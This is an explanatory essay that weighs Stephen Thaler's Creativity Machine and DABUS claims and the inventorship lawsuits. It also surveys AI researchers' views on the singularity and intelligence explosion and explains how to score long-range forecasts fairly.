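Imagination Engines' *Relevant Scientific Papers by S. L. Thaler* lists several kinds of publication. The 1995 paper in Neural Networks and a 1998 paper on hard compounds in the Journal of Alloys and Compounds appeared in established scientific journals. PC AI, where Thaler outlined the materials search in 1996, was a computer magazine. Medical Hypotheses, where he linked creativity to madness in 2016, is a journal for speculative ideas. He also co-wrote papers on using networks to predict how armour and spacecraft shields withstand impacts, which is useful engineering but has little bearing on machine creativity.

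So referees reviewed the basic effect and at least part of the work on materials. Thaler's broader claim that his machines outperform people rests mainly on his own word. The patents add little support, because examiners judge whether a device is new, not obvious and adequately described, normally without building it. No patent office would have tested the statement in *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* that the machine supplies an equivalent of free will.

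The materials search deserves to be taken seriously. It found known hard compounds that were missing from the training data, which is a fair test and suggests the critic had learned something real about hardness. But a full assessment also needs a count of the highly ranked formulas that were soft or impossible to make. The carbon nitride was also not a new idea, since the physicists Amy Liu and Marvin Cohen had predicted in 1989 that it would be extremely hard.

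It is also unclear that the first network was needed. Thaler counted only about 10,000 pairs of elements. If each element appears one to five times in a formula, those pairs give at most 250,000 formulas, and the critic could have scored them all. Thaler conceded that the machine's advantage might not seem significant for such simple compounds, but argued that it would show with hydrocarbons, which are far more numerous. To demonstrate that advantage, he would have had to compare the complete machine with the critic alone.

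Any programmer can reproduce the virtual input effect by adding noise to a trained network, but it is unclear whether anyone outside Thaler's company reproduced the materials or music results. Thaler described the longer materials runs as highly proprietary. In 2004 Lloyd Reshard of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who admired the technology, told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that nobody could buy a software package to apply a Creativity Machine to a problem. He was working with Thaler to change that.

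Publishing results lets outsiders check them, as a more recent project shows. In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published about 380,000 crystals that their networks predicted to be stable, and reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures the networks had found. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri then reviewed the list and found little in it that was at once new, credible and useful. Thaler's half-million compounds may include good ones, but outsiders would have to see the list and try to make them to find out.

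Thaler's commercial work has some independent support. He showed Weber a contract with Gillette for the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush, so the company did hire him. But the contract alone doesn't establish how much of the crossed-bristle design came from the machine and how much from Gillette's engineers. DABUS's result in simulated trading is hard to believe. The system earned 1 per cent a day, which would multiply an investor's money by 12 over 250 trading days, but it had not traded with real money.

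Accounts differ even on the founding anecdote. Thaler trained a network on Christmas carols, destroyed it, and got a line about all men going to "good earth". Imagination Engines dates this to Christmas Eve 1988 and the St. Louis Post-Dispatch to Christmas Eve 1989, and the wording also differs. The rest of the network's output is missing, which matters more than the date, because a striking line means much more if it was one of ten than if Thaler picked it from ten thousand.

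The claim of sentience has the weakest support. A signal that strengthens some ideas and weakens others is an ordinary part of machine learning, and calling it adrenaline doesn't make it a feeling. Thaler argued in 1998 that a network can learn to associate its own noise with a sense of being alive, that it is then conscious, and that to find out whether it is conscious you can "just ask it". But a network trained to report a feeling will report it whether or not it feels anything.

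### Later generators and critics

Thaler's design resembles the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced in 2014. A GAN also pairs a network that produces things with one that judges them. The European application for *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* (1997) traces Thaler's invention to a US filing of October 1994, so he had the general idea of pairing two such networks about twenty years earlier.

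A GAN, however, feeds noise into the generator's input and keeps its connections fixed while it produces an image, whereas the Creativity Machine adds noise to the connections themselves. The GAN's critic learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns by tracing the critic's judgment back through both networks. Thaler's original critic learned in advance what people find useful or attractive, and mainly selected from what the noise produced. A GAN can therefore learn to make realistic faces from scratch, while the early Creativity Machine varied what it had already learned. Thaler later added versions in which both networks learn, and patented one in 2008.

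Thaler suspects that GANs infringe his patent, and told Weber that he had invented "most of the AI you're hearing about nowadays". Google declined to comment to Weber, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, did not reply. The resemblance is not evidence of copying, because Goodfellow could easily have reached his design without hearing of Thaler. Programs that generate candidates and test them go back to the early years of AI, and in 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described a learning system in which one part acts and another evaluates the results.

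Thaler was right in the 1990s about some important things: a trained network can generate as well as classify, controlled randomness helps it do so, and a second program can sort the good results from the bad. People who use language models now control randomness in a similar way, with a setting called temperature that gives predictable text when low and nonsense when very high. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch paired a language model with a program that scored its suggestions, and found new mathematical constructions that other people could verify. This is good evidence that generating and selecting can lead to discoveries, but it doesn't show that Thaler's machines made the ones he claimed.

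### Press, critics and replies

Journalists were interested in Thaler from the start. Scientific American wrote about his dying networks in 1993, and New Scientist put the Creativity Machine on its cover. According to Imagination Engines, the New Scientist article ended with an AI expert comparing the Creativity Machine to a perpetual motion machine. Thaler replied that his machine runs on entropy, which is always plentiful, and does not create energy.

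That answers an objection about physics, but the expert was probably complaining that the machine seemed to get ideas from nothing. A better answer is that noise generates varied ideas and the critic selects among them, much as mutation and natural selection work in evolution. This makes the Creativity Machine possible, but it also means that the standards for selecting ideas come from the people who trained the critic.

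The music blog Soho the Dog's *the merry go round broke down* (2007) made this point about an album on which the machine improved its tunes in response to Thaler's facial expressions. The blogger objected that the machine just tried permutations until Thaler smiled, whereas a composer imagines an emotion and then tries to express it. The objection shows that the machine was not composing on its own, since a human listener acted as the critic. It is a weaker argument about creativity in general, because many human composers also try things until something sounds right.

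Some scientists were more sympathetic to the underlying idea. Robert Kozma, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that creativity needs a little noise, and the neurobiologist Walter Freeman thought the brain needs noise to work properly. Neither was confirming Thaler's results. Kozma was building a similar system, which Thaler considered derivative.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch looked through Thaler's website and responded to the claims of sentience by telling Weber, "My BS detectors scream." Andreas Mershin, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works with Thaler on detecting cancer by smell, values the technology but thinks the talk of conscious machines distracts from it.

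Weber describes Thaler as marginal in mainstream AI and reluctant to collaborate for fear of theft. In 1998 Thaler blamed the field's resistance on "human chauvinism", pride and dislike of outside ideas, and he compared doubts about his carol-writing network to racism. Some researchers may well have dismissed him unfairly, but someone whose machine did nothing could make the same accusations, so they can't replace a test. His secrecy and the lack of usable software probably limited the uptake of his work more than prejudice did.

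### The inventorship and authorship cases

By Thaler's account, DABUS conceived two inventions in 2018 without being told to invent anything: a food container with a fractal surface and a flashing emergency light. Its output for the container began "Food drink in fractal bottle" and mentioned faster heating. Thaler applied for patents at the US and British patent offices and 16 others, naming DABUS as the inventor. He told Weber that naming himself would have been dishonest, even criminal. In the 1990s, however, he was listed as the inventor on the patent for the self-training network.

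The US Patent and Trademark Office refused the applications, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* in August 2022. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this means a human being. They said they did not need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. An inventor must normally sign a statement that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, and Thaler had signed for DABUS. The judges declined to decide whether an AI can hold beliefs, but noted that nothing in the record showed that one could. The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023.

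The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Thaler in December 2023. It held that the Patents Act 1977 requires an inventor to be a natural person, and that owning DABUS did not entitle him to patents on what it produced. The court took as given his account that DABUS had made the inventions on its own. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

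Judges in both countries could therefore decide the cases without finding out how DABUS works. If the law allows only people to be inventors, it excludes any machine, however capable. A win for Thaler would also have proved little about whether DABUS can invent. South Africa granted him a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new.

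The copyright case concerned *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of a railway tunnel surrounded by purple flowers. Weber attributes it to DABUS, but Thaler's application named the "Creativity Machine" as its author. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, a federal district court agreed in August 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the decision in March 2025.

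The appeal judges again relied on the wording of the law. The Copyright Act gives ownership to the author, usually measures the length of protection by the author's life, and refers to an author's heirs and signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but the court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

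Thaler's British litigation was about patents. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the UK's 1988 copyright act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Under that rule, a court could have given Thaler's picture a legal author without deciding whether the machine was creative.

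## How AI researchers received the idea

AI researchers who objected to singularity predictions did so for different reasons. Some expected human-level machines, but much later than Kurzweil did. Others accepted a date close to his but rejected the runaway improvement that Good had expected to follow. Still others thought scientists should not spend time on the subject.

### Public debates from 2000 to 2008

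In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, as did John Holland and John Koza, two pioneers of programs that improve by variation and selection. Hofstadter found the forecasts disturbing and hard to dismiss, and was bothered that so few of his colleagues would discuss them.

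Kurzweil often says that Stanford gathered AI experts from around the world after his 1999 book came out. By his account, most agreed that a machine would pass the Turing test but thought it would take a hundred years rather than thirty. No independent record of this poll has come to light. Hofstadter's symposium is the closest match, but its panel was small and included Moravec and Merkle, who were sympathetic to Kurzweil, so it could not have measured expert opinion. The hundred years may come from the symposium's title, though that is a guess. Kurzweil uses the story to show that specialists have since moved towards his date, but surveys of researchers are much better evidence for that.

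In May 2006 Stanford hosted the first Singularity Summit, where Hofstadter again urged scientists to examine Kurzweil's claims. An institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded helped to organise it, so the event is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed.

That November David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, debated Kurzweil at MIT over whether engineers could build conscious machines or only superintelligent "zombies", which would behave intelligently without experiencing anything. Gelernter thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever make a conscious mind out of software, but in a magazine article the next year he allowed that software could be intelligent without being conscious. His objection therefore hardly applied to Kurzweil's forecasts about what machines would do.

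The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted much of its June 2008 issue to the singularity. The neuroscientists Wolf Singer and Christof Koch mainly disputed the date, doubting that researchers would soon understand the brain well enough to copy it. Koch had no objection in principle, and in the same issue he and Giulio Tononi argued that a machine could be conscious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker disputed the mechanism. Brooks expected machines to reach the human level eventually, but gradually. Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity", a remark that Walsh later quoted, and compared faith in processing power to faith in pixie dust.

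### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The first organised response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, convened a panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher Margaret Boden. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

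In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". They wrote that Kurzweil and others had perhaps best captured the utopian view of AI. They also wrote that the public, science fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the opportunities and challenges of practical applications. Horvitz told the New York Times that summer that technologists were offering almost religious visions.

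The chairs' report is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, but the chairs published no vote, no dates and no argument for why an intelligence explosion was unlikely. AAAI had planned a focus group on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but the second group in the report dealt with shorter-term problems such as privacy and malicious software.

The panel's recommendations are also hard to reconcile. The group that studied long-term concerns wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, while some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better. Nobody can confidently call an event improbable before agreeing on what would count as one. The confidence may have come from the state of the field, since the chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called its progress somewhat disappointing. The neural network successes in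 speech and image recognition that changed the field came a few years later.

### Whether the subject was legitimate

The essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. Amnon Eden and his co-editors had started work on the subject in 2009, when they could not tell exactly what the critics were attacking. They ran conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, then asked authors with opposing views to write essays, and printed a short rebuttal from a known critic after each essay.

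Eden later complained that much of the criticism aimed to stop the debate rather than win it. Critics called the singularity a religious idea, or "the rapture of the nerds", and an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites for worrying about AI. Eden also thought films had misled people. Critics attacked the plot of *The Terminator*, in which machines hate humanity, although most serious authors worried about machines that were indifferent to it.

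Eden is right that the comparison with religion doesn't settle the debate. It may explain why some people find a singularity attractive, but whether a machine can design a better machine is an engineering question. His evidence that the debate was healthier than it looked is weaker. None of the participants in his conference sessions argued that the risks of AI should be ignored, but people who held that view were unlikely to travel to Barcelona to discuss them. He also claimed that experts largely agreed on when human-level AI would arrive, but conceded that they lacked a good measure of whether AI systems were becoming more intelligent.

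### Walsh's arguments and the replies

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, considered the idea seriously and rejected it. He thought mainstream researchers had neglected it partly because many of its supporters came from outside AI and mixed it with ideas such as extending human life. In 2016, like many colleagues, he expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years (2046 to 2056), but he doubted that they would then increase their intelligence exponentially by redesigning themselves.

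He adapted an argument from Vinge that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This works well against the hardware-parity argument but less well against Good's, which assumes a machine at least as clever as its designers. If a machine equal to a human researcher ran a thousand times faster, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, though it would still have to wait for its experiments.

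Walsh also asked why the human level should be a turning point, since intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to people and humans have no special place in that range. The usual reply is that people are the only animals that can design intelligence. Walsh called this circular, because it assumes that people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. Observers can test this assumption by watching whether AI systems take over the work of AI researchers.

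Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it, and he considered this one of the strongest arguments. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made the improvements to the networks' learning method. Human beings also find it easier to learn a skill than to become better learners in general. The best reply is that designing learning methods is itself a task, and a machine could learn to do it. In 2016 this was mostly speculation. Ten years later AI systems were writing most of the code inside the leading AI companies, so Walsh's distinction had become less sharp, although people still chose the goals.

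Walsh also argued that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level, and that some problems will stay out of reach however fast computers become, either because no general method can solve them or because they need computing time that grows faster than any exponential. He conceded that he had no reason to place the ceiling close to the human level, and that much of AI consists of finding good approximate answers to such problems. Good's prediction could still come true despite these limits.

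In 2017 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. He reached similar conclusions on several points but thought a singularity was more likely. Walsh's remaining argument was that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Neither man could settle it because nobody had made the necessary measurements.

### What the surveys measured

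In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, invited 549 people to estimate when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI society and the 100 most cited AI authors. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the most cited authors. The median dates for a 10 and a 90 per cent chance were 2022 and 2075, which is little evidence of the agreement that Eden described.

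The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in journals, and defines human-level machine intelligence more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of all four editions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest edition, which came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024.

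A later AAAI panel asked researchers how likely current methods were to produce general intelligence, rather than when it would arrive (AAAI, 2025). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to do so.

| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Question | Result |
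|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Even chance by 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Same | Even chance by 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Same | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed (10%) | Same | Even chance by 2042 |
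| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 | Will scaling current approaches produce general intelligence? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |

Low response rates make the exact dates uncertain. Suppose half of the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts analysis, or 790 of the 19,874 people invited, expected human-level machines by 2042. If all the invitees outside the analysis expected a later date, the true share among everyone invited would be 4 per cent, and if they all expected an earlier one, it would be 96 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the survey alone where the true share lies between them.

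The survey samples could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. But AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Changes between editions of a survey are more reliable than any single date, as long as similar people answer each time. AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six publication venues between 2022 and 2023, so some of the twelve-year drop in the forecast might come from the wider sample.

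The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more than sampling does. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date by which machines could automate every occupation was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task, although a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the gap. It is probably partly because respondents think of a "task" as something short and clearly defined, but of an "occupation" as the whole job of a surgeon or novelist. AI Impacts also found that people give later dates when asked for the chance by a certain year than when asked for the year with a certain chance. So "researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" is shorthand for an average over several framings of one question.

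These dates don't show whether researchers believed in the singularity. In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman machines at least five years before the survey's median date for human-level ones, yet he rejected the singularity altogether. Müller and Bostrom asked separately how soon human-level machines would lead to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. The most cited authors gave 5 and 50 per cent. If human-level machines had an even chance of arriving by 2040 and a 10 per cent chance of then leading to a rapid jump, the chance of both was about 5 per cent. This figure is rough, since the two medians may come from different people, but it shows that a date of 2040 implied little belief in a sudden explosion.

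AI Impacts has come closest to asking researchers about Good's argument. Its survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023, a little over half of the researchers asked gave this argument at least an even chance of being broadly right, but fewer than a third called it likely. Their divided views differed greatly from the "overall skepticism" of the 2009 panel, although the panel and the survey differ too much for an exact comparison.

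The surveys' most quoted figure is the risk of catastrophe. In the latest edition, the median answer was a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. This figure doesn't measure belief in an intelligence explosion either, because someone who expects slow progress and bad government could give the same answer.

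### The intelligence explosion as a practical risk

By 2026 some of the field's leading figures had taken up the idea the AAAI panel had doubted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that governments should urgently prepare for one. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This is a weaker claim than Good's because it doesn't require a single machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

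Their model makes Walsh's argument about diminishing returns measurable. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ.

Here λ says how much extra labour speeds up research, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* grows in step with *A* and

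d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β).

Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues use average values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and find that each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so progress is more than ten times faster after nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

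This model is close to Solomonoff's 1985 model, but its exponent is 1.39 instead of 2. It also reaches infinity, about 19 months after full automation. Chan and colleagues reject the infinity, as Solomonoff did, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

The evidence for *r* is thin. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the 90 per cent range extends below 1. If *r* were 0.8 and β stayed the same, the nine doublings would take more than six years instead of 17 months. The true *r* may be lower than estimated because companies were rapidly buying more computing power during the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from hardware. It could also be higher, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial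 training.

A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop. If researchers must test new ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They also write that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion. They provide the clearer definition and the measurable quantity that some AAAI panellists had asked for in 2009, but they give no date for an explosion, so there is no forecast to score.

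Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees mostly agreed that AI would become capable of developing AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian article on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent said that AI which improves itself with little human help already exists, and 35 per cent thought it was between three and 25 years away. The poll is too small to tell us much about the whole field, but the wide spread of answers suggests that respondents understood self-improving AI differently.

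Some researchers still rejected the idea. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed a sudden takeoff. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. Their argument is mainly about effects outside the laboratory, so someone could accept it and still expect research inside AI companies to speed up sharply.

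### Why opinion shifted

The shift is partly a change in the claim. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claims that AI will speed up research and help to build better AI, which is a more qualified claim than Vinge's. A researcher could have rejected "the singularity" in 2009 and accepted Altman's claim in 2026 while changing their views very little.

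New evidence probably explains most of the rest of the change in opinion. The AI Impacts median moved by only two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote in October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. This explanation is still an inference, since publicity after ChatGPT could also have changed opinions.

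Evidence alone can't explain the disagreement, because LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are more about how technology changes history than about the technology itself. Their argument fits the quarrel with Narayanan and Kapoor well, but the dispute over *r* less so, because better measurements could settle much of it.

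AI researchers have had incentives both to promote the idea and to play it down. AI companies can attract investors by suggesting that their products may soon transform the world, and strict rules could burden smaller rivals more than large ones. But Chan and colleagues ask for outside auditors inside AI companies and possible limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which would also constrain the companies that employ some of them. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. In 2009 researchers had reasons to play the idea down, since the field had suffered before from promises it could not keep. Nobody has measured how much these incentives affected what people said.

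A change of generation explains the least. Hinton and Barto were senior researchers long before the AAAI panel met. Horvitz, who chaired that panel, and Sheila McIlraith, who sat on it, both co-wrote the 2026 paper. Neither necessarily changed their mind, because the 2009 report recorded the panel's overall view and not each member's. Younger researchers may have had more influence on the surveys, which don't follow the same people from one edition to the next, but a field doesn't replace its members in a year. Asking the surviving members of the 2009 panel what they think now would be a better test.

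## How to score a long-range forecast

Surveys show how many researchers believed a forecast. Finding out whether it came true is a separate job, and graders who already know what happened can easily do it unfairly. A fair procedure has seven steps:

1. Find the forecaster's original wording.
2. Split compound claims into parts.
3. Fix the date, the resolution criterion (the observation that settles whether the claim came true) and the forecaster's confidence before looking at outcomes.
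4. Include every prediction, not a selection.
5. Use several graders who work independently.
6. Compare the results with a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "no change".
7. Report ambiguous cases separately.

### Turning a prediction into a testable claim

The first step is to state the forecast correctly, and even good scholars get this wrong. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) writes that Kurzweil's 2005 forecast put the singularity around 2030, once humanity had 10¹⁴ times as much computing power as in 2005. The date in Kurzweil's book is 2045, and Fisher and Severini, who give page references, also place his singularity in the mid-2040s. Donoho may have confused the singularity with human-level AI, which Kurzweil expected by 2029.

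Donoho's figure of 10¹⁴ fits 2045 much better than 2030. Under the formula in Kurzweil's appendix, computing power per dollar grows about 58-million-fold between 2005 and 2030, and about 50-trillion-fold by 2045. Rising expenditure would increase both numbers, but it could hardly close the gap between the 2030 figure and 10¹⁴, which is almost two million times larger. Anyone who relied on Donoho's date would mark the forecast as a failure in 2031, fourteen years before the date Kurzweil gave.

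Splitting a prediction into parts matters because many predictions bundle several claims. Legg's "proto-AGI", for example, was to combine several abilities, including movement and language. A strict grader would fail the whole prediction if only movement were missing, and a generous one might pass it for language alone. Grading the parts separately avoids both problems, but the whole needs its own grade too, because it is a much bolder claim than any one part. If five parts each have an 80 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Splitting can also go too far, as it would if "People will carry small, cheap, wireless computers" were counted as three successes.

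The stages of a technology also need separate grades. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) distinguishes feasibility, demonstration, deployment, commercial adoption and large-scale economic effects. In January 1997, for example, Janet Baker of Dragon Systems and Kurzweil both told Wired magazine that commercially viable programs for continuous speech recognition were two or three years away, and Dragon began selling one that June. In the same article, *Happy Birthday, HAL*, Garfinkel (1997) expected computers to match the speech recognition of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, by 2001, but they did not. A forecast of "speech recognition by about 2000" was therefore right if it meant a commercial product but wrong if it meant HAL's level of performance.

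The hardest part of scoring a long-range forecast is often choosing the criterion. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives examples of precise and vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to be judged wrong, since the actual level was about 370. A 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only played chess well would count. Another from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could mean thousands of users or billions, so a grader who knows the history of the internet can choose a meaning that makes the forecast succeed or fail.

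Some forecasts are hard to check even when they are precise. One made in 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but the numbers differed substantially, and one source covered only people aged 15 and over.

When no measurement will settle a claim, a forecaster can name judges in advance. The review's notes on the Open Philanthropy site describe a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether a disputed type of nuclear reaction would prove effective before 2019. The question named two judges and a panel of three physicists to settle any disagreement between them. The same arrangement could work for "greater-than-human intelligence", though the forecaster would then partly be predicting the judges' decision.

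The criterion also has to match what the forecaster meant. In a 2018 study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, the analyst Carie Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972.

Forecasters leave out their confidence more often than any other detail. In 1961 the US military chiefs gave the planned invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but nobody told President Kennedy, who probably read it as more encouraging. If a forecaster wrote only "likely", a grader can score the claim at both 60 and 90 per cent and report whether the choice changes the result.

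### Complete lists and independent graders

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. People who think it works list old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics list failures. If a forecaster made 100 claims and 30 came true, an admirer could list ten hits and a critic ten misses, and both lists would be accurate.

A complete list includes forecasts that the forecaster later revised. Doug Lenat, who was building a database of common sense called Cyc, believed in 1983 that ten years' work would enable it to start learning English on its own. In 1997 he told Garfinkel that he would like to say it would get there by 2001. A grader who recorded only the 2001 date would leave out the failed forecast from 1983.

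Even large studies end up scoring only some of the forecasts they collect. In 2012 Mullins published an analysis for the US Defense Department that began with 300 documents containing 2,279 forecasts. According to New Space Economy, 2,092 of these were good enough to assess, but her team verified only 1,055. If products that succeeded left more documents than products that failed, the verified half would make forecasters look more accurate than they were.

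Open Philanthropy had a similar problem with its own staff's forecasts. By March 2022 they had made 2,850, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had been scored. It also warned that the person who made a prediction usually scored it. A public forecaster who sells books has more reason to score generously than Open Philanthropy's staff, whose incentive to do so was fairly weak.

Two graders can often agree by chance. If each independently marks a random 80 per cent of claims as true, they will agree on about 68 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. If the graders agree on 84 per cent of these claims, their kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

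### The Brier score and the baseline

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's stated probabilities were from what happened. For *N* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), it is

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ(*p* − *o*)².

A score of zero is perfect. Suppose someone makes ten claims at 90 per cent confidence and six come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, which is better. The forecaster was right more often than not but was far too confident, and would have scored 0.24 by saying 60 per cent every time.

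A forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so honesty is the best strategy. The second part depends only on the event, so comparing scores across subjects is misleading. As Muehlhauser notes, people who forecast sport or the weather may score better than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier.

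A baseline helps to correct for this, but always saying 50 per cent is a very weak one. Someone who predicted each year that human-level machines would not arrive that year would have been right for decades without knowing anything about AI, so a researcher who correctly expected no breakthrough in a given year deserves little credit. For hardware, the natural baseline is the existing trend, and a forecaster who predicted faster computers has to do better than someone who just extended that trend.

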